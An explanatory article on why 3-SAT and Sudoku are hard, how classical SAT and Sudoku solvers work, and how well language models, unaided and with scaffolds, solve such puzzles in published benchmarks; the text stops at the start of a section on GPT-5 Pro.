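# Why Large Language Models Struggle with 3-SAT and Sudoku, and What Scaffolding Changes

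## What are 3-SAT and Sudoku, and what makes an instance hard?

3-SAT and Sudoku are constraint satisfaction problems, which consist of variables, the values each variable may take, and rules that the chosen values must jointly obey. Timetables, seating plans and many planning tasks have the same form. Classical programs called solvers, which search for a solution by a fixed procedure, handle large instances (particular formulas or puzzles) in a fraction of a second. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much less reliable when they work through such instances in text. They get worse as the rules become more restrictive, although the best models improved sharply during 2026.

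In 3-SAT every variable is either true or false. Each rule, called a clause, joins three variables or their negations with "or", and a solution has to make every clause true at once. Here is a formula with four variables and three clauses:

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D) and (not B or not C or not D)

Setting A true, B false and C true solves the formula, whatever the value of D. A makes the first clause true, C the second, and "not B" the third. If A alone changes to false, the first clause becomes false, so the whole answer fails even though the other two clauses still hold. A formula is satisfiable if it has at least one solution and unsatisfiable if it has none.

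A 3-SAT problem can be put in everyday terms without changing its logic. *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) turns each clause into a diner in a group choosing a shared menu. Zoe likes ravioli and dislikes pie and burgers, so she accepts any order that includes ravioli, leaves out pie, or leaves out burgers. The task is to find an order that every diner accepts.

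A Sudoku has 81 cells, each of which takes a digit from 1 to 9. Each of the 27 rows, columns and 3×3 blocks must contain nine different digits. The clues fix some cells in advance, and a proper puzzle has exactly one completion. Williams (2026), in *Measuring Sudoku Difficulty*, counts 810 pairs of cells that must differ, so each digit restricts 20 other cells. He also proves that two different completed grids always differ in at least four cells, so changing one digit in a valid grid never produces another valid grid. Sudoku can also be written as a SAT problem with 729 true-or-false variables, one for each possible digit in each cell.

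### Quick to check, slow to find

A program can check a proposed 3-SAT solution in one pass through the clauses, confirming that each has at least one true part. To check a completed Sudoku grid, it confirms that the grid matches the clues and that no digit repeats in any of the 27 rows, columns and boxes. Finding a solution is harder. The obvious method tries every combination of values, and $n$ true-or-false variables have $2^n$ combinations, which is 1,024 for ten variables and about $10^{30}$ for a hundred.

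Cleverer methods exist. Cook (2026), in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, describes one that Monien and Speckenmeyer published in 1985. Apart from a factor for the length of the formula, its running time grows as $\varphi^n$, where $\varphi$ is the golden ratio, about 1.618. For a hundred variables that cuts $10^{30}$ to roughly $10^{21}$, a billionfold saving. It is still exponential growth, in which every extra variable multiplies the work by a fixed factor. (These are worst-case figures. Solvers do far better on most formulas.)

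NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers come with evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and that a program can rewrite any other problem in NP as a 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT would therefore give one for every problem in NP, and P, the class of yes-or-no problems solvable in polynomial time, would equal NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists. 2-SAT, which has two variables per clause instead of three, does have a polynomial-time algorithm.

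A satisfying assignment is a quickly checked proof that a formula is satisfiable, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that works for every unsatisfiable formula. Sudoku has a similar asymmetry. Williams treats completing a puzzle and proving that the completion is unique as separate tasks, because the proof has to rule out every other grid.

NP-completeness describes how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, but a standard Sudoku has a fixed size. Only finitely many 9×9 puzzles exist, so some fixed amount of time is enough to solve any of them. Yato and Seta proved NP-completeness for generalized Sudoku, in which the grid can be arbitrarily large, and Williams points out that this result does not directly describe the effort a 9×9 puzzle takes. The NP-completeness of Sudoku therefore does not explain why a model fails on an ordinary puzzle.

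### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi conjectured that 3-SAT not only lacks a polynomial-time algorithm but requires exponential time. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time $2^{cn}$ in the worst case. Other researchers then used it as the premise for many further results. The 1985 algorithm corresponds to a $c$ of about 0.69. Better algorithms could lower that number, but not all the way to zero if the hypothesis is true.

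The hypothesis is false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026 in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed a day later. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

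Lance Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives OpenAI's new bound for a formula with $n$ variables and $m$ clauses:

$$(n+m)^{O(1)} \cdot 2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

The first factor is polynomial and matters little. In the exponent, $n$ is now multiplied by $\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}$, which shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so the new exponent eventually drops below $cn$ for any positive constant $c$ in the hypothesis.

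The multiplier falls very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and without the constant hidden in the $O$, it is still about 0.97 at a million variables and reaches one half only at $2^{256}$ variables, a number with 78 digits. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (Szeider, 2026) calculates from the original paper's parameters that the version attaining the stated bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses. No computer's memory could hold a larger input. The new algorithm is therefore slower than the one from 1985 on any formula that anyone will ever solve, and nobody has a reason to change solvers.

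The result also does not settle P versus NP, because the new running time is still more than polynomial. Fortnow adds that it brings nothing new for problems such as the Traveling Salesman, since rewriting them as SAT formulas takes too many extra variables. The result matters little for language models. It undercuts the argument that they fail at 3-SAT because 3-SAT needs exponential time, but that argument was already weak. Hazra and colleagues tested models on formulas with at most ten variables, where even exhaustive search has at most 1,024 assignments to try. At that size, worst-case growth explains very little of the difficulty, and how tightly the clauses restrict the possible assignments is a better guide.

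### Counting solutions, and the phase transition

For random formulas, a short calculation measures that room. A clause on three different variables rules out exactly one of their eight combinations, the one that makes all three parts false. A random assignment therefore satisfies a random clause with probability 7/8, and $m$ independently drawn clauses with probability $(7/8)^m$. Since there are $2^n$ assignments, the expected number of solutions is

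$$2^n \times (7/8)^m.$$

With ten variables and 20 clauses, this comes to about 71 solutions, or one assignment in 14. With 43 clauses, it comes to about 3.3 solutions, or roughly one assignment in 310. A formula like the second is called "tightly constrained". A guess, or a choice that looks reasonable, often succeeds on the loose formula but almost never on the tight one.

The average number of solutions is a misleading guide to whether a random formula is satisfiable. As Hazra and colleagues explain, half of random formulas are satisfiable near 4.267 clauses per variable. The average doesn't fall to one solution until about 5.19 clauses per variable, because a minority of formulas with huge numbers of solutions pulls it up. For 100 variables and 427 clauses, the average is about 220,000 solutions, although roughly half of such formulas have none.

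Below that ratio nearly every large random formula is satisfiable, and above it nearly every one is unsatisfiable. The change happens within a narrow range of ratios, which shrinks as the number of variables grows. Researchers call it a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing. With ten variables, the ratio corresponds to about 43 clauses, though the change is gradual for formulas this small.

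The hardest formulas fall in the same range. Hazra and colleagues plot the mean running time of MiniSAT, a standard solver, against the number of clauses per variable, and it peaks sharply near 4.267. With few clauses, there are so many solutions that most early choices can lead to one. With many clauses, a bad choice leads to a contradiction almost at once, so the solver can rule out many assignments early. In between, a formula may have one solution or none, and the solver can search for a long time after a wrong choice before it reaches a contradiction.

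This easy-hard-easy pattern describes average difficulty at a given size, so a ten-variable formula at the peak is still trivial for a solver. A phase transition also does not make a problem hard by itself. 2-SAT has one at one clause per variable, but it can be solved in polynomial time at any ratio of clauses to variables.

### Why guesses measure Sudoku difficulty better than clues

Sudoku shows a similar curve when the clues are random. Prates and Lamb (2018), in *Problem Solving at the Edge of Chaos*, ran two solvers on 100,000 random puzzles for each number of clues and counted backtracks, the times a solver had to undo a choice that led to a contradiction. The average peaked at 26 clues for one solver and 27 for the other. For puzzles from a Sudoku website, the peak was also at 27.

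The number of clues is a poor guide to how hard an individual Sudoku puzzle is. Removing clues from a random puzzle usually allows more completions, but a proper puzzle has exactly one completion whether it has 17 clues or 40. Its difficulty depends on how much a solver can deduce from the clues.

Williams tested this on 32,000 proper puzzles, 500 at each clue count from 17 to 80. Two elementary deductions were enough to solve 29,658 of them: filling a cell when only one digit is possible there, and placing a digit when only one cell in a row, column or block can take it. CP-SAT, a widely used constraint solver, recorded no branches on any of the 32,000, meaning it never had to try out a value during its search, though it still made deductions and ran preliminary tests. That includes all 500 puzzles with 17 clues, the fewest that can fix a unique solution.

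He then took 64 puzzles, each with 21 to 26 clues, from a collection of notoriously difficult ones. They had more clues than the sparsest puzzles in the main set, but neither elementary deduction could fill a cell at the start, and CP-SAT had to branch on all 64.

A deduction settles a cell for good, but a guess opens two or more alternatives, each of which may need further guesses before the solver can rule it out. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang et al., 2025) therefore used guesses to grade Sudoku-Extreme, the benchmark of very hard 9×9 puzzles it introduced. The fast solver tdoku backtracked an average of 22 times per puzzle, against 0.45 for Sudoku-Bench, a set of handmade puzzles. The Sudoku-Extreme test set holds 422,786 puzzles, according to *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026), with between 17 and 25 clues each, according to *Self-Aware Markov Models for Discrete Reasoning*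 (2026). Williams's benchmark contains 4,500 puzzles in the same clue range, and CP-SAT solved every one without branching. A result on "Sudoku with 17 to 25 clues" could therefore refer to puzzles of very different difficulty.

The number of guesses is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the solver as well as the puzzle. *Difficult Sudoku Puzzles Created by Replica Exchange Monte Carlo Method* (2013) defines difficulty as the number of guesses needed to confirm a unique solution, and averages it over 100 runs because it changes with the cells the solver happens to pick. Other measures of effort can be even less stable. Williams renamed the digits of one 17-clue puzzle in several ways, which does not change its logic. Under a formulation that treats digits as quantities, the number of arithmetic steps needed to prove uniqueness ranged from 0 to 15,563.

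Pelánek (2014), in *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles*, reports that backtracking counts predict how hard a puzzle is for people much less well than measures that imitate how people solve it. An average of 22 backtracks shows that simple deduction is not enough to solve Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, but it does not show how hard any one puzzle will be for a person, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to do so for a language model.

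### Language models and scaffolds

A language model is a large neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of one). Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer ends. This procedure never changes earlier tokens, so the model can correct a wrong digit in a Sudoku grid only by generating more text.

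Writing out a solution straight away is therefore risky, and most current models first generate intermediate steps, called written reasoning or chain of thought. These steps become part of the text the model uses to compute later tokens, so they can hold partial results, failed attempts and corrections. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce long written reasoning, usually by reinforcement learning. This training rewards certain outputs, such as correct final answers, and makes similar outputs more likely. DeepSeek R1, which Hazra and colleagues compared with four more conventional models, is an early example of a reasoning model.

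An unaided model answers without code, a solver or any outside check. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, checks its output or directs its attempts. It might run a solver on a puzzle that the model has translated into the solver's input format, or run a search program the model wrote. It might also send a failed grid back to the model with a list of the broken rules. This requires a checker, which is a program that tests a proposed solution against every constraint. A checker for 3-SAT or Sudoku takes only a few lines of code.

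## How do classical solvers find a solution?

Most classical solvers build a solution one variable at a time. After each choice, they derive the values it forces (propagation). If a choice leads to a contradiction, they undo it and try another (backtracking).

### Backtracking and unit propagation

The Davis–Putnam–Logemann–Loveland algorithm (DPLL), published in 1962, combines the two for SAT. Its main rule of inference concerns literals, which are variables or their negations. If every literal in a clause is false except one, and that one has no value yet, it has to be true. Marques-Silva, Lynce and Malik (2008), in *Conflict-Driven Clause Learning SAT Solvers*, call the repeated use of this rule unit propagation. DPLL works as follows:

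1. Apply unit propagation until nothing new follows.
2. If all the literals in some clause are false, go back to the most recent choice with an untried value, erase everything after it, and try that value. If no such choice remains, the formula is unsatisfiable.
3. If every variable has a value and no clause is false, stop: this is a solution.
4. Otherwise pick a variable without a value, give it one, and return to step 1.

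Here is a small formula, with ¬ for "not", ∨ for "or" and ∧ for "and":

$$(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3) \land (\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3)$$

Suppose the solver always tries true before false. It sets $x_1$ true, which leaves two open literals in every clause, so no other value is forced yet. Then it sets $x_2$ true. Now $(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3)$ requires $x_3$ to be true and $(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$ requires it to be false. The solver erases $x_3$ and switches $x_2$ to false. The clause $(\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3)$ then forces $x_3$ to be true, and the search ends with $x_1$ true, $x_2$ false and $x_3$ true.

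(Setting $x_1$ false would have satisfied all three clauses at once. The original DPLL has a second rule that catches this: $x_1$ appears only in negated form, so making it false can do no harm. The example leaves that rule out.)

A solver does less work than exhaustive search when contradictions appear early. In a formula with 100 variables, a contradiction after two choices rules out a quarter of all $2^{100}$ assignments without the solver having to complete any of them.

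### Learning from contradictions

DPLL does not record why a branch failed. Suppose the three clauses above belong to a larger formula, and the solver makes 50 unrelated choices between setting $x_1$ and setting $x_2$. It reaches the contradiction over $x_3$ and switches $x_2$ to false. If it later has to revise one of the 50 choices, it will try $x_2$ true again and reach the same contradiction. In the worst case it does this $2^{50}$ times.

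Conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL), which dates from the mid-1990s, removes this repetition. The solver keeps a list, called the trail, of every value it has set, the reason for the value, and the number of choices in force at the time. At the moment of the contradiction in the small example, the trail reads:

| Value | Reason | Choices so far |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ true | choice | 1 |
| $x_2$ true | choice | 2 |
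| $x_3$ true | forced by $(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3)$ | 2 |

The clause that fails is $(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$. The solver combines it with the clause that forced $x_3$, using a rule called resolution: when one clause contains a variable and another contains its negation, drop both and join what is left. The result here is

$$(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2).$$

This new clause follows from the two old ones. If $x_3$ is true, the failed clause requires $x_1$ or $x_2$ to be false, and if $x_3$ is false, the other clause requires the same. The solver adds the new clause to the formula and goes back to the point where only $x_1$ had a value. The clause then forces $x_2$ to be false, and $x_3$ must be true, as before. If the solver had made 50 unrelated choices between $x_1$ and $x_2$, it would jump back over all of them. As long as it keeps the clause, $x_1$ and $x_2$ can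 never both be true again.

Marques-Silva and colleagues give an example in which a learned clause lets the solver undo several choices at once. A contradiction appears after the fifth choice. The solver traces it back and learns a clause with only two literals, one of which got its value at the second choice. It therefore returns to the second choice and discards the third, fourth and fifth. The fourth choice had nothing to do with the contradiction. The third helped cause it, but the learned clause holds whatever value the third choice assigns.

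Learning can also shorten proofs. A CDCL solver can reuse a learned clause many times, but DPLL has to derive the same fact again in every branch. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* (2023) explains that some unsatisfiable formulas have proofs that are exponentially shorter with reuse than any proof without it.

Modern solvers tend to branch on variables that took part in recent contradictions. They delete learned clauses that seem unlikely to help, and find newly forced values without rescanning the whole formula. They also restart often, erasing all their choices but keeping the learned clauses. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* describes a race between 20-year-old solvers on new hardware and new solvers on 20-year-old hardware, which showed that better algorithms account for more of the progress since the 1990s than faster computers do.

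### The same search on a Sudoku grid

A Sudoku solver tracks the digits that each empty cell could still take, called its candidates. Placing a digit removes it from the candidates of the 20 cells it restricts, which may leave some of them with only one. Players call such a cell a naked single. A hidden single still has several candidates, say 2, 5 and 8, but is the only cell in its row that can take the 8. These are the two elementary deductions that solved most of Williams's puzzles.

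Stronger deductions combine the candidates of several cells. If two cells in the same row each have only the candidates 2 and 6, one must be 2 and the other 6, so no other cell in the row can take either digit. The same reasoning applies to three cells limited to the same three candidates, and to larger sets. All-different propagation covers every such case by removing any candidate that appears in no valid way of filling a given row, column or block. Because it is applied to one group of nine cells at a time, it can still leave the puzzle unsolved.

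The solver then has to branch. *Solving Every Sudoku Puzzle* (Norvig, 2006) gives a complete program, about a page of code, that uses only naked singles, hidden singles and search. On one hard puzzle, the singles leave 61 cells open, with about $4.6 \times 10^{38}$ combinations of candidates. The program branches on only nine of those cells and tries 25 possibilities.

It always branches on a cell with the fewest candidates. One cell in that puzzle has seven candidates, so a blind guess there is wrong six times out of seven, while another has two, so a guess is wrong half the time. A cell with no candidates left also exposes a dead end immediately. In *Nerd Sniped*, the programmer t-dillon measured the effect of this rule on 1,465 hard puzzles. A very basic solver that takes the cells in a fixed order needs about 1.37 million guesses per puzzle, compared with 647 when it uses the fewest-candidates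 rule.

The same essay shows that this basic solver is essentially DPLL. The rules of Sudoku can be written as 8,829 clauses: 81 require each cell to contain a digit, and 8,748 forbid a repeated digit in a row, column or block. But the way a problem is written can matter as much as the choice of solver. Unit propagation on these clauses finds naked singles but misses hidden ones. It finds both if we add 243 clauses such as "the 8 in row 3 goes in column 1, or column 2, ...". The extra clauses follow from the others, so they don't change the solutions, but they let unit propagation deduce more.

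After a wrong guess, a solver can restore the earlier grid exactly in either of two ways. It can copy all the candidate sets before each guess, as Norvig's program does, or it can log every change and undo the changes in reverse order. Norvig prefers copying because one guess can lead to many candidates being removed across the grid.

### Exact cover, constraint programming and local search

Sudoku is also an exact cover problem. It can be written as a table with 729 rows, one for each way of putting a digit in a cell, and 324 columns, one for each requirement. One requirement is that the top-left cell contains a digit, and another is that row 3 contains an 8. Each placement meets exactly four requirements, one each for its cell, row, column and block. A solution is a set of 81 placements that meets every requirement exactly once.

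Donald Knuth's dancing links, from 2000, is a fast way to run a backtracking search on such a table. The program stores the entries in linked lists, where each entry points to its neighbors on both sides. To remove an entry, the program makes the two neighbors point to each other. The removed entry still points to both of them, so the program can later put it back in the same place by changing two pointers. To undo a guess, the program puts the removed entries back in reverse order.

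Constraint programming solvers accept richer rules than clauses. A user can state that nine cells are all different, or that a sum stays below a limit, and the solver applies a propagation method designed for that kind of rule. CP-SAT, the solver that needed no branching on any of Williams's 32,000 main puzzles, combines this with clause learning, in which the solver turns the deductions behind a contradiction into a clause it can reuse. Outside puzzles, CP-SAT ranked second in one category of the 2026 Pseudo-Boolean Competition, where the constraints are weighted sums of true-or-false variables. It solved 175 of 208 instances, according to CRIL, a French computer science laboratory that lists the results.

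Local search instead starts with a value for every variable, right or wrong, and changes one at a time to reduce the number of broken constraints. If it starts on the earlier three-clause formula with $x_1$ and $x_2$ true and $x_3$ false, only $(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor x_3)$ is broken. Changing $x_3$ repairs that clause but breaks $(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$. Changing $x_2$ breaks $(\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3)$ instead. Only changing $x_1$ solves the formula. In larger problems, local search can reach an assignment where no single change helps, so these programs sometimes accept a worse assignment, or a random one, to escape.

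Local search can be very fast on formulas that have solutions, but it cannot prove that a formula has none. If it has found nothing after an hour, the formula may be unsatisfiable or the search may have been unlucky. *Position* (Kong, Zhang and Liu, 2026) cites a 2007 study of simulated annealing, a local search method that randomly accepts some moves that make the current attempt worse. The method's success rate fell as low as 30% on 25×25 Sudokus of critical difficulty.

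### Soundness, completeness and certificates

A solver is sound if it never draws a false conclusion or returns an invalid solution. It is complete if, given enough time, it always finds a solution when one exists and proves there is none otherwise. DPLL is both sound and complete, because unit propagation only sets values that the clauses force, and the search backtracks past a variable only after ruling out both of its values. Marques-Silva and colleagues point out that clause learning preserves both properties, because every learned clause follows from the original formula by resolution. Local search is sound if it checks its answer before returning it, but it is incomplete.

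These are properties of algorithms, and a program that implements one can still have bugs. A wrong "satisfiable" answer is easy to detect, but a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer used to be much harder to detect. In the early solver competitions, the organizers could detect this error only if another solver found a solution to the same formula.

Solvers now write a certificate of unsatisfiability, a file that lists the clauses they learned, ending with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. A separate program, the proof checker, confirms each line. To see how, add two clauses to the small formula: $(x_1)$ alone, and $(\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$. The five clauses together have no solution, and the certificate needs only two lines:

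- $(\lnot x_1 \lor \lnot x_2)$. The proof checker supposes that this clause is false, so that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are both true. Unit propagation then produces the contradiction over $x_3$, so the clause must hold.
- The empty clause. Now $x_1$ is true because a clause says so, the previous line makes $x_2$ false, $(\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor x_3)$ makes $x_3$ true, and the added clause $(\lnot x_1 \lor x_2 \lor \lnot x_3)$ fails. No choice remains to undo.

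The proof checker makes no guesses, and it does not matter how the solver found its clauses. Some of these checkers also have a computer-checked proof that they are correct.

Certificates can be huge. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* mentions one of more than 200 terabytes, produced when researchers used a SAT solver to settle a long-standing question about Pythagorean triples. Checking is usually practical, though. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that it takes roughly as long as solving. The competition allowed 5,000 seconds for solving and 45,000 for checking, and did not count an instance as solved if the proof checker ran out of time. The 2026 rules, published in SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, also require certificates from every solver in the main track. In the parallel track, where solvers run on many processor cores at once,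 a solver only has to show its solution when it reports one.

### How fast are they?

On ordinary 9×9 Sudoku the answer is microseconds. t-dillon's *Tdoku* compares solvers on two sets of about 49,000 puzzles each, one with 17 clues per puzzle and one from a collection of the hardest known. The times are averages per puzzle on a laptop:

| Solver | 17-clue puzzles | Hardest puzzles | Guesses per hardest puzzle |
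|---|---|---|---|
| Tdoku, a specialized solver | 2.7 microseconds | 41.7 microseconds | 65 |
| MiniSat, a general SAT solver | 198 microseconds | 1,931 microseconds | 104 |
| A version of Norvig's program | 115 microseconds | 2,477 microseconds | 179 |

At 41.7 microseconds each, the 422,786 test puzzles of Sudoku-Extreme would take under 20 seconds to solve. The general solver, which has no special code for Sudoku, needs about 2 milliseconds for a puzzle that most people can't solve.

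A solver that is fast on average can occasionally take far longer. Norvig ran his 2006 program on a million random grids, and more than 99.95% took less than a tenth of a second, but one took 189 seconds. That grid had several solutions, so it was not a proper Sudoku. When he shuffled the order in which the program tried digits and ran the grid 30 times, 27 runs finished in under 0.02 seconds and the other three took about 190 seconds each. A single bad guess near the start can make a run 10,000 times slower. This is a good argument for restarts, because a solver that stops early and begins again in a different order will probably avoid the bad guess.

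SAT solvers face much larger problems. Competition formulas can have thousands or millions of variables and clauses, as Vanhove notes in a thesis on clause learning, and competitions leave out many of the easy ones. In 2025 the winner of the main track solved 327 of 400 formulas, with a limit of 5,000 seconds for each. The best parallel solver solved 337 with a limit of 1,000 seconds. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) reports that solver code rewritten by language models solved 347 of the same 400 formulas, compared with 334 for the official winner on the team's hardware.

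The 2026 competition used a new set of formulas, so its counts are not comparable with those from 2025. According to SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a conference report from the Karlsruhe group behind the parallel solver Mallob, the main-track winner solved 276 formulas within 5,000 seconds each. On 32 cores, Mallob solved 300 within 1,000 seconds each. With 25 times as many cores (800) and a fifth of the time limit (200 seconds per formula), it solved 301.

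### Exponential cases and formal input

Every year all the solvers fail on some formulas, and mathematicians understand why a few kinds of formula are hard. Suppose a formula states that $n+1$ pigeons sit in $n$ holes with no two in the same hole. Counting shows that this is impossible, but resolution has no way to count. Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A plain CDCL solver derives everything by resolution, so it needs exponential time on these formulas whatever its branching order. Haken's theorem concerns only resolution, so it holds whether or not the Exponential Time Hypothesis is true.

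Solvers can handle particular cases with other techniques. For example, the pigeons are interchangeable, so a program can add clauses that fix their order, and the solver doesn't have to refute every rearrangement separately. This is called symmetry breaking, and the 2026 main-track winner combines a symmetry-breaking tool, Satsuma, with the CDCL solver Kissat. No such remedy works for every formula, and a complete solver's guarantee doesn't limit how long it will take. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* warns that a solver may not answer within a reasonable time.

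The other limit is the input. SAT solvers read a plain format called DIMACS, in which numbers stand for variables, a minus sign means "not", and a zero ends each clause. The three-clause formula looks like this, after a first line that gives the number of variables and clauses:

```
p cnf 3 3
-1 -2 3 0
-1 -2 -3 0
-1 2 3 0
```

Somebody has to turn a seating plan or a timetable into such a file, a step called formalization, and the solver cannot check whether the file matches the original problem. If the first minus sign is missing from the line `-1 -2 -3 0`, the search that ran into a contradiction earlier succeeds, with all three variables true. Any checker that reads the file will accept this answer because it satisfies every clause, even though it is wrong for the original problem.

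## How well do unaided models solve 3-SAT?

The best reasoning models of 2025 could judge whether formulas with up to about ten variables were satisfiable almost without error. At 25 variables, GPT-5 regularly made mistakes, and at 50, most of its attempts ran out of time. SAT solvers handle formulas with thousands of variables. The newest models tested were GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do at the end of 2026.

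Scores for "solving 3-SAT" also depend on what a model has to deliver, which can be any of three things:

- **A verdict.** The model answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". A coin toss is right half the time.
- **An assignment.** The model gives a value for every variable, and a checker tests it against every clause. Luck helps much less here, especially on tightly constrained formulas.
- **Grounds for saying that no assignment exists.** Solvers write certificates for this, but most studies of language models accept the bare word "unsatisfiable", which may be a guess.

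### Up to ten variables

In April 2025 Hazra and colleagues tested five models on about 5,000 random formulas with one to ten variables, at most 110 clauses, and one to eleven clauses per variable. MiniSAT labeled each formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, and a second program counted its solutions. The researchers presented the formulas to the models either as menu problems or as lists of signed integers, much as in DIMACS.

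In one version of the test, models only had to say whether a formula was satisfiable. In the other, which the researchers call the search version, they had to give a satisfying assignment, or two empty lists if none existed. A score on the search version therefore reflects both how well a model finds solutions and how well it recognizes when there are none.

GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3 all did well on the search version of 3-SAT when formulas had either few or many clauses per variable. Their accuracy fell to about 10% in between, around the phase transition, and putting solved examples in the prompt did not raise it.

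Many formulas in this region have no solution, so a program that always returned two empty lists would probably have scored higher than ten percent. To score this low, the models must often have offered an assignment when none existed. Their accuracy recovers at high clause counts, where nearly every formula is unsatisfiable. Hazra and colleagues suggest that the models may simply associate long inputs with unsatisfiability, so the recovery is not clear evidence of reasoning.

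The share of assignments that solve the formula was a better predictor of success. Among satisfiable formulas, the four ordinary models succeeded more often when this share was larger, both near the phase transition and away from it. This is consistent with a model writing down a plausible assignment and rarely repairing it, since such an assignment is more likely to be correct when the formula has many solutions.

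DeepSeek R1, the only reasoning model of the five, did far better. It was more accurate around the phase transition than the other models were on easy formulas, and its accuracy stayed about the same whether a formula had many solutions or few. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, largely with reinforcement learning, and V3 did about as badly as the other ordinary models. The gap between R1 and V3 is therefore good evidence that R1 did better because of the further training rather than the size or design of the network.

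R1 still made many mistakes on the hardest formulas. It recognized most satisfiable formulas as satisfiable but often failed to find a satisfying assignment, so a correct verdict of "satisfiable" is weak evidence that a model has solved the formula. R1 was nearly perfect on 2-SAT, while the ordinary models' accuracy dipped near the 2-SAT phase transition.

All of these formulas are small enough for a short program to try every assignment almost instantly.

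### Up to 16 variables, and a task closer to proof

*SATQuest* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested slightly larger formulas, with three to 16 variables and four clauses per variable. The largest have 64 clauses and 65,536 possible assignments, which is still a very small problem for a solver. The clauses vary in length, so these are general SAT problems, not strictly 3-SAT. Each of the 140 test items pairs an unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one that differs only in the signs of some literals. A model got credit for its verdicts only if it judged both formulas correctly.

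The model had five tasks, two of which were giving a verdict and finding an assignment. In the third, it had to satisfy as many clauses as possible. In the last two, it was given an unsatisfiable formula and had to name either a minimal set of clauses whose removal makes the formula satisfiable or a minimal set of clauses that cannot all be satisfied together.

A model comes closest to showing that a formula has no solution when it names the contradictory clauses. If it names six, a program can confirm that no assignment satisfies all six and that removing any one makes the rest satisfiable. A model that had only guessed "unsatisfiable" would have no such clauses to name.

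The researchers also wrote every problem in four formats: mathematical notation, DIMACS, and two stories about friends who want crunchy or chewy cookies. These are the accuracies averaged over all tasks and formats:

| Model | Type | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | reasoning | 56% |
| DeepSeek R1 | reasoning | 42% |
| QwQ-32B | reasoning | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | ordinary | 38% |
| DeepSeek V3 | ordinary | 36% |

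The averages cover very different tasks. Models generally did best on verdicts, somewhat worse on assignments, and much worse on the two tasks that required a minimal set. So it was harder to say which clauses clash than to say that some do. (Part of the drop comes from the word "minimal", because an answer with one clause too many counts as wrong.)

R1 is only six points ahead of V3 here, a much smaller lead than in the menu test. The format explains part of the difference. R1 and QwQ-32B did well in mathematical notation, but their accuracy on assignments fell by 9% and 10% when the same formulas were written in DIMACS, which uses fewer symbols. The stories were harder still. GPT-4.1 and V3 were less sensitive to the format, though weaker overall.

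Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized ordinary model, by rewarding it for correct assignments on formulas with three to eight variables, all in mathematical notation. Its success rate on the test formulas, which have up to 16 variables, rose from 13% to 71%. When the task was written as a story about cookies, its success rate fell from 4% to less than 1%. The improvement carried over to larger formulas but not to a different description of the same problem. A language model's SAT score therefore applies only to the way the formulas were written.

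### BeyondBench and its averages

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 101 models on 44 kinds of freshly generated problems. Ten of these make up the "Hard Suite", including SAT, Sudoku and the Tower of Hanoi. The SAT formulas have three to eight variables and five to 20 clauses, so they are smaller than the largest in either of the previous tests, and often less constrained. If each clause has three variables, even a formula with eight variables and 20 clauses has about 18 solutions on average among its 256 possible assignments. The benchmark discards unsatisfiable formulas, so it does not test whether models can recognize them.

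On the Hard Suite as a whole, o3 averaged 62%, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B 59%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%. These averages are weak evidence of SAT ability, because a model could fail every formula and still average 60% overall from the other nine tasks. GPT-5 scored highest at 72%, but its runs included tools such as code execution, so this is not an unaided score. Srivastava and colleagues report that without tools, accuracy over the whole benchmark fell by 17% for GPT-5 and by 44% for the much smaller GPT-5-nano.

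### GPT-5 Pro and the nine puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine kinds of puzzle at rising levels of difficulty. Its SAT puzzles were a purer test of producing assignments, because every formula was satisfiable and a program accepted an answer only if it gave every variable a value and satisfied every clause.

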